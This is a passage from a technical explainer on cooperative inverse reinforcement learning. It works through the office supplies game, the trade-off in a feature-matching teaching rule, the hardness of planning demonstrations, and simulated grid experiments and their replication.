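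Now suppose the robot expects an expert demonstration. An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three options are equally good, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the expert makes one of each. If the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It then expects 90 staples to be worth 67.5 and 50 staples and 50 paperclips together to be worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. The table shows the robot's response to each demonstration.

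| Demonstration | Robot's mean θ | Robot makes | Total true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 0.25 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Consider a person with θ = 0.49, who very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1, so an expert makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. The person loses 0.02 in the demonstration but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes afterwards.

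In this case, the robot wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. But an expert demonstration would have given it a mean of 0.25, which is much further from the truth.

The person should make one of each whenever 51 is more than both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ. Setting 51 = 92(1 − θ) gives the lower limit, θ = 41/92, or about 0.446, and by symmetry the upper limit is 51/92, about 0.554. An expert would make one of each only at θ = 0.5. Expert behaviour is therefore not the person's best response to a robot that expects it, which proves the theorem.

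A reviewer of the 2016 paper thought the original proof was mathematically unsound. Hadfield-Menell (2021) later wrote out the strategies in full in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, where readers can check them by hand.

The advantage remains even when the robot realizes what the person is doing. If the person makes one of each, a robot that knows the new thresholds infers that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, where the mean is still 0.5. If the person makes two staples, the mean is now about 0.22, so the robot still makes 90 staples. The robot's replies stay the same, so the person has no reason to change either, and the two strategies are in equilibrium. Russell finds the solution the same way, by alternating between the players' best responses until nothing changes.

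Russell adds that the robot ends up acting just as it would if it knew θ exactly, which is very nearly true. A robot that knew θ would make 50 of each from θ = 4/9 (about 0.444) upwards, slightly below the person's threshold of 0.446. At θ = 0.445, getting the robot to make 50 of each would gain 0.05 but lose 0.11 in the demonstration, so the person makes two staples and lets the robot get it slightly wrong.

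### When teaching stops paying

Averaged over all values of θ, the gain in this example is much smaller. Expert demonstrations earn a total of 69 on average, and the best demonstrations earn 69.27. An expert demonstration already gets the robot 67.5 of the 67.8 it could earn with full knowledge, so there is little left to teach. The best demonstrations help only people whose θ falls between the two thresholds, which is about 11% of the range, and nobody gains more than 5.

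To see what the benefit depends on, let the robot make B of one item or C of each, in place of 90 and 50. As long as the robot still replies to each demonstration in the same way, the person compares (2 + B)(1 − θ) with 1 + C. The range of θ over which one of each is the better demonstration has width

(2C − B) / (2 + B)

or zero if this is negative.

| Robot makes, of one item | Or, of each | Values of θ for which teaching pays | Share of the range |
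|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 500 | 0.445 to 0.555 | 11.1% |
| 90 | 50 | 0.446 to 0.554 | 10.9% |
| 9 | 5 | 0.455 to 0.545 | 9.1% |
| 90 | 46 | 0.489 to 0.511 | 2.2% |
| 90 | 45 | none | 0% |

Such a small sacrifice gains so much because the robot produces more than the person. A person with θ = 0.45 gives up 0.1 in reward by making one of each. With the original robot this gains 0.5, so it is worth doing. With a robot a tenth as productive it gains only 0.05, so the person should make two staples instead. The same reasoning applies to a robot that will repeat a task many times, since the person gives up the reward once but benefits each time the robot does the task.

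But scale alone isn't enough. The original robot makes 100 items if it mixes and only 90 if it specializes, so a person who is nearly indifferent loses a lot when it specializes. If it could make only 45 of each, specializing in the item the person prefers would never be worse than mixing. The person would then have no mistake to prevent, and the expert demonstration would be best however productive the robot was.

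Teaching also requires a robot that learns enough from the demonstration to change what it does. Suppose the robot expects noisy choices, as in maximum-entropy IRL. If the optimality parameter λ is below about 0.34, the robot's mean θ stays above 4/9 even after it sees the person make two staples, so it makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples whatever the person does. The person then does best by maximizing reward during the demonstration.

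### Do the human and robot need different abilities?

Another reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper asked whether the theorem holds only because the person and the robot have different actions in the example, and what would happen if they had the same ones.

The difference matters in the office supplies game. If the robot can make only what the person can, then B = 2 and C = 1, and the formula gives a width of zero. Giving the person the robot's options has the same effect. An expert would then make 50 of each when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, and the robot would do the same, which is what the person wants.

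Demonstrating the optimal choice is best whenever the robot faces the same one-step decision as the person, with the same options and rewards. That choice is optimal for every θ that the robot considers possible after seeing it, so it is also optimal for the mean θ. The robot can copy it, and both players then earn the most they can.

Two players with the same actions can still face different decisions. On the grid, the person and the robot both move one cell at a time, but they may start in different places. Suppose the reward depends only on where a run ends. The dock is worth 1, the doorway 0.8, the staircase −1 and anywhere else 0. The robot initially believes that each landmark's value is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, independently of the others. The person starts within reach of all three landmarks, but the robot will start too far away to reach the dock.

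An expert steers to the dock and earns 1. The robot learns that the dock is the best landmark and slightly lowers its estimates for the other two, to about −0.2 each. It can't reach the dock, and it avoids the other two because it expects them to have negative reward, so it earns 0. If the person steers to the doorway instead, the robot wrongly concludes that the doorway is the best landmark and goes there too, and together they earn 1.6. The robot's mistake does no harm because it can't reach the dock. If the doorway were worth less than 0.5, two visits to it would earn less than one visit to the dock, and the expert demonstration would be better.

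The kitchen game of Malik and colleagues also provides experimental evidence. Both players choose from the same ingredients to prepare a single meal, so the robot has to supply whatever is still missing, and copying the person would often be a mistake. With a robot that expected expert behaviour, the pair made the right recipe 69.8% of the time when the simulated human acted as an expert, and every time when the human chose actions to teach the robot. The benefit of teaching was far larger than in the office supplies game, and it can't come from a difference in the players' abilities.

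So the reviewer was right about the example but not about the theorem in general. The answer depends on whether the robot will face a choice that the expert's behaviour doesn't settle.

### Best responses and shared codes

The theorem states that in some apprenticeship games, expert behaviour is not the best response. It does not imply that teaching always does better than expert behaviour, or that the gain is usually large.

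Hadfield-Menell also describes a game in which expert behaviour is a best response but the pair could still do better. The game is played on a grid with grass, dirt, lava and a target. The person either likes lava or dislikes it equally strongly, and the robot considers both equally likely. No route in the demonstration can change how much lava there is, but afterwards the robot must choose between a world with lava and one without. Its mean weight for lava is zero, so it picks at random. The person can't fix this alone, because a robot that expects expert behaviour won't learn anything about lava from any route.

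But if there are two equally good routes through the demonstration, the players could agree beforehand that one means "I like lava" and the other means "I don't". The robot would then always choose the right world, and sending the message wouldn't reduce the reward from the demonstration. This is also an equilibrium, and a better one. The opposite code would work just as well, so a robot that assumed the wrong code would choose the wrong world every time.

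The office supplies game has this problem too, although Russell describes its equilibrium as the only one. Suppose the robot treats two paperclips as a request for staples, and two staples as a request for paperclips. A person who wants staples should then make two paperclips, and the robot will be right to respond with 90 staples. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. With this perverse code they earn 68.3 on average, only about one less than with the sensible one. But if the person used the sensible code with a robot that expected the perverse one, the average would fall to 24.8. People would presumably settle on the sensible code, because it resembles what they would do anyway.

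Teaching also takes effort, which the reward function in these games leaves out. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that with complicated robots, a nearly optimal demonstration could be easier for a person to give than an optimal lesson. The teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as how to do the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, and warn designers not to assume otherwise. Their theorem gives users a reason to do this, but whether users do is an empirical question.

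A person who wants to teach also has to find a good demonstration. In the office supplies game, this only means comparing three totals. On the grid, there are far too many routes for the person to work out what the robot would learn from each one and how it would then behave, so they need a shortcut.

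## How the teaching rule balances reward against feature matching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a shortcut that compares routes only by their feature counts. The person first works out the target features φ_θ, which are the average feature counts the robot expects from someone with weights θ. The person then demonstrates the trajectory

τ = argmax [ φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖² ]

where "argmax" means the trajectory that gives the expression in brackets its highest value. The first term is the reward the person earns during the demonstration. The second is a penalty for showing the robot something other than the target. To compute it, one subtracts the two lists of counts feature by feature, squares the differences, adds them up and multiplies by the trade-off parameter η. With η = 1, a squared distance of 1 cancels out one unit of reward.

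A robot that sees the feature counts it would expect from a person with weights θ should infer that the person has those weights. The person computes these expected counts, φ_θ, once and doesn't have to simulate the robot's learning for every possible route.

### One route in place of many

In the three-route example, the routes have counts (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and the person's weights are (0.5, 0). With λ = 1, the target is (1.32, 0.68). This is the average of the three routes' counts, weighted by the probability the robot assigns to the person taking each route. The person gives only one demonstration, so the rule searches for a single route with counts close to this average.

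The squared distances from the target are 0.92 for (2, 0), 0.20 for (1, 1) and 3.49 for (0, 2). The table shows the score of each route under the rule.

| η | Score of (2, 0) | Score of (1, 1) | Score of (0, 2) | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.40 | −1.74 | (2, 0) |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.30 | −3.49 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | −0.85 | 0.09 | −6.97 | (1, 1) |

Switching from (2, 0) to (1, 1) lowers the reward by 0.5 and the squared distance by 0.72. The switch is worthwhile once η exceeds 0.5/0.72, or about 0.70. The third route is never worthwhile because it has the lowest reward and is the furthest from the target.

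With more demonstrations, the person could bring the robot's estimate closer to the true weights. Two runs of (1, 1) and one of (2, 0) average (1.33, 0.67), from which a maximum-entropy robot infers that the weights differ by 0.52, close to the true difference of 0.5. One reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper asked whether the experimental results might be due to the robot seeing only one trajectory. In this small example, at least, teaching is awkward because the robot sees only one demonstration.

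### A shifted target

Completing the square turns the rule's two terms into one. Expanding the squared distance and collecting the terms that contain φ(τ) gives

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

= −η‖φ(τ)‖² + φ(τ)·(θ + 2ηφ_θ) − η‖φ_θ‖²

= −η‖φ(τ) − (φ_θ + θ/(2η))‖² + φ_θ·θ + ‖θ‖²/(4η)

The last two terms are the same for every trajectory, so they don't affect the choice. The rule therefore picks the trajectory whose feature counts are nearest to

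φ_θ + θ/(2η)

This target is the robot's expectation, shifted in the direction of higher reward. The smaller η is, the larger the shift. In the example, η = 0.5 moves the target from (1.32, 0.68) to (1.82, 0.68), which is nearest to (2, 0). With η = 1, the target moves only to (1.57, 0.68), which is nearest to (1, 1). At the threshold, η = 0.70, the shifted target is (1.68, 0.68), which is equally far from (2, 0) and (1, 1).

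As η approaches 0, the shifted target moves towards infinity in the direction of θ. The trajectory whose features are nearest to such a distant point is the one whose features extend furthest in that direction. This is the trajectory with the highest reward, so the rule gives the expert demonstration. As η grows, the shift shrinks towards zero and the rule picks the closest match to φ_θ, regardless of reward. Between these extremes, raising η never increases the chosen trajectory's reward or its distance from φ_θ.

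### What λ does to the target

The optimality parameter λ also affects the choice, because it determines φ_θ. The next table gives the η above which the person in the example should switch to (1, 1).

| λ | Target features φ_θ | Switch to (1, 1) when η exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | (1.16, 0.84) | 0.37 |
| 1 | (1.32, 0.68) | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | (1.46, 0.54) | 2.99 |
| 4 | (1.85, 0.15) | never |

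At λ = 0 the robot expects everyone to behave randomly, so the target is (1, 1) whatever θ is. The target then carries no information about the person's weights, and the robot can't learn from any demonstration. The rule doesn't account for this, so when η is above 0.25, a person following it still gives up half a unit of reward to match the target.

As λ grows, the target approaches the expert's own counts. Once λ is above about 1.67, the target is closer to (2, 0) than to (1, 1), so the route with the highest reward also matches the target best. When λ is very large, the target is also less informative, because anybody who prefers the dock, slightly or strongly, has a target close to (2, 0). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that very small and very large values of λ both map many values of θ to the same expected counts, so a person can best distinguish between values of θ when the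 robot expects a moderate amount of noise.

### Distance as a substitute for regret

A demonstration succeeds if the robot then acts well. This is usually measured by regret, the true reward the robot loses by acting on the weights it inferred instead of the true ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that regret is the correct measure of how well two sets of feature counts match, but that they use squared distance because regret takes a lot of computation. For every candidate route, the person would have to run the robot's IRL algorithm, plan the robot's later behaviour under the inferred weights, and calculate the reward for that behaviour under the true weights.

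Using distance has some theoretical support. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, two behaviours whose feature counts are close must earn similar rewards. But this gives only an upper limit on the difference in reward, and distance differs from regret in several ways.

The rule penalizes distance from the target, so a surplus counts against a route as much as a shortfall does. For example, the rule penalizes the route (2, 0) for collecting more closeness to the dock than the target does, even though the person wants more closeness.

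Distance also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the robot's designers multiply closeness to the doorway by ten, so the routes become (2, 0), (1, 10) and (0, 20). The person doesn't care about the doorway, so rewards, behaviour and regret stay the same. But the η at which the rule stops selecting the expert demonstration falls from 0.70 to 0.014. Doubling the length of a demonstration has a similar effect. It roughly doubles the reward but quadruples the squared distances, so the same η puts about twice as much emphasis on matching.

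Most importantly, the formula doesn't account for what the robot will do after the demonstration. It gives the same result whether the robot will work for five minutes or five years, and whether it will start next to the dock or at the other end of the building. Only η, a single number, can be adjusted for these differences, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose it by cross-validation before their experiments.

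### The rule in the office supplies game

The game with paperclips and staples has a known exact solution, so we can use it to see how much the choice of η matters. If the features are the numbers of paperclips and staples, the person's options have feature counts (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The weights are (θ, 1 − θ), where θ is the value of a paperclip. As before, the best response is to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

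The robot in the original game assumes a perfect expert, so φ_θ is the expert's choice. For a person with θ = 0.49, the target is two staples. Making two staples earns the highest immediate reward and incurs no penalty, so the rule selects it for every η. The rule therefore doesn't select the action that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used to prove that teaching can be worthwhile, in which the person gives up some immediate reward.

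The rule does better if the robot expects some noise. A robot with λ = 1 responds to each demonstration as the original robot does, so the person's best response doesn't change. But the target for θ = 0.49 becomes (0.99, 1.01), almost exactly one of each. With η ≈ 0.064, the rule switches demonstrations at θ = 41/92 and θ = 51/92, and picks the best one for every θ.

With η = 1, the rule would recommend making one of each to anyone with θ between about 0.22 and 0.78. A person with θ = 0.25 would then get a total reward of 51, instead of the 69 they would get by making two staples. If the robot could make only 45 of each item instead of 50, the expert demonstration would be best for everyone, so with any η above 0 the rule would recommend a worse demonstration to some people. The targets and distances are the same in all these cases, so they don't determine the right η, and finding it would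 require solving most of the problem first.

### Smaller errors, higher regret

A demonstration can also make the robot's estimate of the weights more accurate yet make it act worse. Suppose the robot is learning from the earlier person with weights (0.5, 0), using maximum-entropy IRL with λ = 1 and limiting each weight to between −1 and 1. After seeing (2, 0), it estimates that the weights differ by 2, the largest difference possible, whereas after seeing (1, 1) it keeps the equal weights it started with. The true difference is 0.5, so when η is above 0.70 and the rule chooses (1, 1), the error in the estimated difference falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

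Suppose the robot has to choose among the same three routes. The robot that saw (2, 0) takes (2, 0) and earns 1, the most possible. The robot that saw (1, 1) has no preference among the routes. If it picks at random, it earns 0.5 on average, so its regret is 0.5. The total reward, including the reward from the demonstration, is 2 with the expert demonstration and 1 with the instructive one.

To choose among these routes, the robot only needs to know which landmark the person prefers. An estimate of 2 has the right sign, so it is more useful than an estimate of 0, which is closer to the true value but has no sign. The expert demonstration is best here, as it is for any one-step decision that the robot faces in the same form as the person, and giving more weight to feature matching only makes the result worse.

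The rule does help in other situations. Suppose the person's weights are (1, 0.8) and a fourth option is to stay in a far corner and collect (0, 0). The target is now (1.07, 0.82), and the rule picks (1, 1) once η exceeds about 0.13. This lowers the reward by only 0.2, from 2 for (2, 0) to 1.8 for (1, 1). With the same limits on the weights, a robot that sees (1, 1) infers weights of (1, 1), whereas one that sees (2, 0) infers (1, −1), as if the person disliked the doorway.

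Suppose the robot then starts where it can't reach the dock, and can either take the (0, 2) route past the doorway or stay in the corner. A robot that learned from the expert demonstration stays in the corner and earns nothing, which leaves the total reward at 2. One that learned from the instructive demonstration goes to the doorway and earns 1.6, which brings the total to 3.4. Compared with giving the expert demonstration, using η = 1 would halve the total reward in the first example and raise it by 70% in this one.

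Research on learned rewards in general has found the same mismatch. In *Do We Use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2022) reviewed measures for evaluating reward learning in human-robot interaction and showed that the two main classes can both fail to indicate how good the robot's behaviour will be. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved that a small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. The main cause is that a robot optimizing the learned reward ends up in different situations from those in its data.

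### Does the robot match features?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues justify the rule by combining two results. Policies with equal feature expectations have equal value, and in the deployment phase the robot should maximize reward under its mean θ. They conclude that when the human gives expert demonstrations, the robot's best policy is to match the feature counts it observed.

The first result shows that matching the person's features is enough to earn what the person earned. It doesn't imply that a robot trying to earn as much as possible will match them, and often the robot shouldn't. If the robot watches the person many times, sees an average of (1.32, 0.68) and correctly infers that the weights differ by 0.5, its best response is to take (2, 0) every time, which earns more than the person did. The robot may also start in a cell from which no route has the feature counts it observed.

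The rule requires the robot to match features when it infers the weights, regardless of how it uses them later. A maximum-entropy robot meets this requirement. If the person could show it feature counts of exactly φ_θ, the true θ would fit perfectly, as would any other weights that produce the same expected counts.

Drieux, Goldszal and Rabasse make this assumption explicit in *EA : Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reimplementation of the 2016 paper. They observe that there is no reason for the features to match unless the robot's IRL algorithm estimates θ by matching them, and that the 2016 paper does not state this. They contrast this approach with adversarial IRL, which learns a reward by training a classifier to tell the human's behaviour from the robot's.

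The theorem about the deployment phase concerns a robot that averages over its belief, and averaging doesn't match features either. Suppose this robot initially believes each weight is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and again assumes λ = 1. After it sees (2, 0), its mean weights differ by 0.50. It would expect someone with those weights to produce counts of about (1.32, 0.68), not the (2, 0) it saw.

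This is also, by coincidence, almost exactly the true difference. The expert demonstration gives this robot an accurate estimate and earns the most reward. If the person follows the rule with η above 0.70 and shows (1, 1) instead, the mean difference is 0 and the robot learns nothing about which landmark the person prefers. The robot that the theorem recommends therefore needs a different demonstration from the robot that the rule assumes.

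### Why ordinary planning doesn't work

To follow the rule, the person has to find the trajectory that maximizes it. If reward were the only term, a planner could do this easily by working backwards from the last step, recording the best action for each cell and the reward it leads to. This works because the best way to continue from a cell doesn't depend on how the robot got there.

The squared distance breaks this property. The square of a sum contains products of different steps' features, so the benefit of visiting a place depends on where the robot has already been. Suppose the target is one unit of closeness to each landmark, and the robot is halfway through its route and has visited either the dock or the doorway. It should go to the other one next, but it can't determine which one that is from its current cell alone.

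*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example with two kinds of reward. An agent first receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4) by chance, then chooses which of the two to receive next. Its score is the smaller of its two totals. An agent that remembers its first reward always chooses the other one and scores 4, but an agent that knows only its current state chooses the wrong one half the time and averages 2.

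The standard solution is to add the running feature counts to the state. The planner then tracks the robot's cell, the time remaining and these counts, and applies the rule's formula to the final counts. It can work backwards again because the counts contain everything it needs from the past. In Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, the choice of each action similarly depends on the target counts and the features the robot has observed so far.

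If nothing happens by chance, the person can work out the whole route in advance and doesn't need to check the totals while driving. Vamplew and Foale list deterministic environments among the exceptions for this reason. Finding the route is no easier, though, because the planner still has to compare routes that reach the same cell with different totals.

With three features between 0 and 1 and 20 steps, each feature's total is between 0 and 20. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 leaves about 200 values per feature, or 8 million combinations for each cell, which a computer can handle. With ten features there are about 10²³ combinations, and trying all 95 trillion action sequences would be quicker.

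No method is likely to avoid this in every case. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) studies objectives that depend non-linearly on how often a single trajectory visits each state and takes each action. It proves that finding the best policy for such objectives is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a huge range of problems that have no known fast method. In the proof, an agent decides at each step whether to include a number in a sum. The proof uses the squared distance between that sum and a target, which is zero only if the two are equal.

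The teaching rule has cases that are just as hard. Suppose a corridor has many rooms, and the robot can enter or skip each one. A single feature goes up by a different whole number in each room. If the person is indifferent to this feature, the robot expects the person to enter each room half the time, so the target is half the sum of all the numbers. Following the rule then means choosing rooms whose numbers add up as close as possible to that target. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. Keeping running totals solves it quickly when the numbers are small, but very large numbers produce too many totals to track.

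The robot sees one run, not the average over a policy's runs. A policy whose average counts are close to the shifted target would be much easier to find, for example with Abbeel and Ng's methods, but its individual runs can be far from the target. For example, a fair coin flip between runs with counts (2, 0) and (0, 2) has average counts of (1, 1), at a squared distance of 0.20 from the target. The two runs are at squared distances of 0.92 and 3.49, which average 2.20.

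*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) showed that this gap also affects imitation learning. In one test, an agent had 12 steps to match an expert who spent a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. A policy that used its history matched the expert perfectly. The best policy for matching the expert on average didn't use its history, and some of its runs missed the target.

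Approximate search is a practical compromise. Santos and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations from the current state and spends more time on the promising ones. They compared it with the policy that best matches the expert on average, using three standard test problems. The search reduced the average squared distance between one run's visits and the expert's from 0.05 to 0.02 on one problem and from 0.07 to 0.04 on another, and tied on the third. In these problems, the search had to track visits to every combination of state and action. A teacher on the grid would need to track only one total per feature. It would also avoid planning over beliefs, which exact methods such as that of Malik and colleagues require.

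### What the paper leaves open

In their paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their method as an efficient algorithm for an approximate best response, but they don't say how they searched for the best trajectory. The dissertation repeats the formula without naming a solver and calls the method a heuristic. A reviewer of the paper complained that η was used without being introduced and that the role of the features was unclear.

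The paper doesn't explain how to calculate φ_θ either. For a maximum-entropy robot, the natural choice is the expectation under its own model, with the λ it assumes and the starting cell it observes. Drieux and colleagues, who had no code from the original paper, instead computed the optimal trajectory from every cell on the grid and averaged the feature counts.

This makes φ_θ an average over starting points instead of over the person's possible mistakes, so it does not depend on λ. In the three-route example, which has only one starting point, the target would be (2, 0) and the rule would always select the expert demonstration. On a full grid, some trajectories would start beside the staircase, so the target would include some closeness to the stairs even for a person who hates them. The rule would then favor moving slightly nearer to the stairs from the middle of the floor, although a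 robot that knew the starting point would not expect such a person to do so.

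## Tests of the teaching rule in simulated navigation

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule with a program in the role of the person. The program steered a robot around a grid, and the robot inferred the reward weights from the route and then drove by itself. The robot's regret was much lower after demonstrations that followed the rule than after expert demonstrations. A group of students later repeated the experiment on a small scale and got a similar but less clear result.

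### The grid and the two demonstrators

The features were radial basis functions, each of which depends only on the distance to a fixed centre. A typical one equals 1 at the centre and fades to zero further away, so it matters only fairly close to the centre. For example, exp(−d²/8) is 0.61 at a distance of two cells, 0.14 at four and 0.01 at six. Both players knew where the centres were, and each weight was uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

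The person started in the middle of the map and steered for half of the time steps. The robot steered for the other half, starting from a random cell, as Hadfield-Menell specifies in the dissertation. The random start matters because a robot that faced the same problem as the person could copy the person's route.

The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, which suits the rule, to get one estimate of the weights, θ̂, and then maximized reward under that estimate.

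Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran the experiment with 3 features and with 10. For each number of features, they sampled 500 reward vectors and tested every one with both an expert and an instructive demonstration. Some rewards are harder to teach than others, so using the same ones for both kinds of demonstration made the comparison fair.

They set the trade-off parameter η beforehand by cross-validation, which normally means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out cases. At η = 0 the rule gives the expert demonstration, so if teaching hadn't helped, tuning could have led them to a value near zero and the two demonstrators would have tied. A well-tuned rule was therefore unlikely to do worse than the expert demonstration, so the size of its advantage is more informative than the fact that it had one.

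### Two routes across the same map

One example in the paper has three landmarks near the middle of the map and two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better area and stays there. The robot correctly infers from this route where the highest reward is, but learns little else. The instructive route visits both areas, and the robot infers a reward map from it that looks much more like the true one.

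When three weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, at least two are positive half the time. Otherwise, there is no second attractive landmark to visit, so the example shows teaching under favorable conditions. The averages over 500 reward vectors include both cases.

### Three measures that disagree

The main measure was regret, the true reward that the robot lost by acting on θ̂ instead of θ.

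The second measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions over trajectories, the one that maximum-entropy IRL predicts for θ̂ and the one it predicts for θ:

D = Σ P(τ | θ̂) log [ P(τ | θ̂) / P(τ | θ) ]

The sum runs over all trajectories, and D is zero when the two predictions are identical. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't specify which distribution comes first. The students used the order above.

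The third measure was the distance between the vector of rewards implied by θ̂ and the vector implied by θ.

These measures can conflict, as they do for the person with weights (0.5, 0) in the three-route example. The robot that keeps its weights between −1 and 1 infers (1, −1) from the route (2, 0) and (0, 0) from the route (1, 1).

| Demonstration | Regret | KL divergence | Distance between route rewards |
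|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.31 | 2.29 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.12 |

By regret, the first demonstration is better, and by the other two measures the second one is.

The measures also agreed poorly in the experiment, where Hadfield-Menell reports a Cronbach's α of .47. This statistic describes how closely several measures rise and fall together, and researchers often want at least .7 before combining them into one score. With three measures on a common scale, .47 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.23. The analysis therefore treated each measure separately.

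### What the experiment found

Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, with both numbers of features. These are the averages, where lower is better:

| Features | Measure | Expert | Instructive | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 3 | KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 98% |
| 3 | Reward distance | 9.7 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 10 | Regret | 16.1 | 4.3 | 73% |
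| 10 | KL divergence | 6.2 | 2.4 | 61% |
| 10 | Reward distance | 15.3 | 13.3 | 13% |

With ten features, the robot's estimate of the reward was almost as inaccurate after an instructive demonstration as after an expert one, but its regret was 73% lower after the instructive one. Presumably it learned the parts of the reward that determined where it should go. A short route can't pass close to ten landmarks, so the robot would have to guess much of the reward map with either kind of demonstration.

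In one version of the paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the gap between the demonstrators was especially large with ten features. In the dissertation, Hadfield-Menell says it was larger with three and takes this as evidence that three features are easier to teach. The averages support the dissertation's account for KL divergence and reward distance, the two measures for which it reports a statistical interaction. The gap in regret was about the same, at 11.1 with three features and 11.8 with ten.

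The difference between demonstrators had an F statistic above 962 and a p-value below .0001 on every measure. F compares the variation that the type of demonstration explains with the variation left over. These values rule out chance, but they don't measure how large the benefit was, because F also grows with the number of cases. In a paired comparison like this one, F is roughly the number of pairs times the square of the standardized improvement, which is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements. With 1,000 pairs, an F of 962 means an average improvement of about 0.98 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. With 100,000 pairs, which are easy to simulate, an improvement a tenth of that size would produce the same F.

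The table of averages is a better guide to the size of the effect, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give neither the size of the grid nor the number of time steps, so readers can't tell whether a regret of 11.3 is most of the available reward or a small part of it. The percentages are easier to interpret, and a 98% reduction is large on any scale.

None of the three measures includes the reward that the person earns while demonstrating. The paper's hypothesis was that the person would prefer the instructive demonstration, and testing this properly would require adding that reward to what the robot earns afterward. With three features, the instructive demonstration increased the robot's reward by 11.1 on average, so the total reward would be higher if the person gave up less than that while demonstrating. This seems likely, since the rule takes the person's reward into account, but the paper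 doesn't report how much the person gave up. In the dissertation, Hadfield-Menell states the hypothesis more narrowly, as a prediction about the robot's reward.

### How much noise the robot should expect

A follow-up varied the optimality parameter λ, which sets how close to optimal the robot expects the person to be. Hadfield-Menell plots regret after instructive demonstrations for λ from about 0.001 to over 10. Regret was lowest at intermediate values, which would be expected if both extremes give people with different weights nearly the same target features.

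The plot's regret axis runs only from 0 to 1. At very low λ the robot learns almost nothing, so its regret should be at least comparable to the regret of 11.3 after expert demonstrations. The plot therefore probably uses a different scale, and only its shape is informative.

The simulated person in this test made no random mistakes, so the best λ described the person inaccurately. However, it left the person more room to communicate.

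*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied the related case in which the person really is noisy or biased and the robot knows exactly how. The paper simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments, with a robot that used Bayes' rule to choose among 64 possible rewards. For seven of the eight, including random noise, the robot learned more about the reward from a person with some degree of irrationality than from a perfectly rational one.

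In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever the reward was. The robot's average log loss, which measures how little probability it gave to the true reward, was 1.383. Giving all four rewards equal probability results in a log loss of log 4, or 1.386, so the robot had learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward put enough weight on speed, and the log loss fell to 0.690, about the same as narrowing the four rewards down to two.

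Although these drivers weren't trying to teach, their behaviour was informative because it varied more with what they wanted. The instructive route on the grid has the same advantage over the expert's. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to be short-sighted when they demonstrate, but say this would need studies with real users.

### The students' replication

Drieux and colleagues repeated the grid experiment for a course at École Polytechnique called Collaborative and Reliable Learning. They used a 10-by-10 grid, gave the person and the robot eight steps each, and ran the simulation 50 times, with 3 and with 10 features. Two random cells on this grid are 6.6 steps apart on average, so a robot with eight steps can often reach one landmark but can seldom visit several.

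In Drieux and colleagues' example with three features, the instructive route went to two of the centres, while the expert simply collected reward. The robot's estimate was closer to the truth after the instructive route. Over the 50 runs, instructive demonstrations generally did better on the same three kinds of measure. But the standard deviations were large, especially for regret, and they call their results less conclusive than the original ones.

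A large standard deviation doesn't necessarily contradict the 2016 result. If F for regret was at least 962, the improvement in regret in the original experiment could have had a standard deviation of up to about 12, slightly more than the average improvement. Some reward vectors leave plenty to teach, and others leave almost nothing. The original experiment could still measure the average precisely because it used 500 pairs per condition. With 50 runs, the standard error of an average is about a seventh of the standard deviation, so an effect as large as the original one should still have been easy to detect. The students don't report a significance test.

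Some choices in the experiment could also have weakened the result. Averaging φ_θ over starting cells meant that the simulated person aimed for something other than what the robot expected to see. The paper describes each feature as the distance to a centre, which grows as the robot moves away, whereas a typical radial basis function shrinks. Its version of maximum-entropy IRL also takes the last cell of the demonstration as given when working backwards to compute the probability of each action. The robot may therefore learn less from where the person chose to stop, which carries much of the information in an expert's route.

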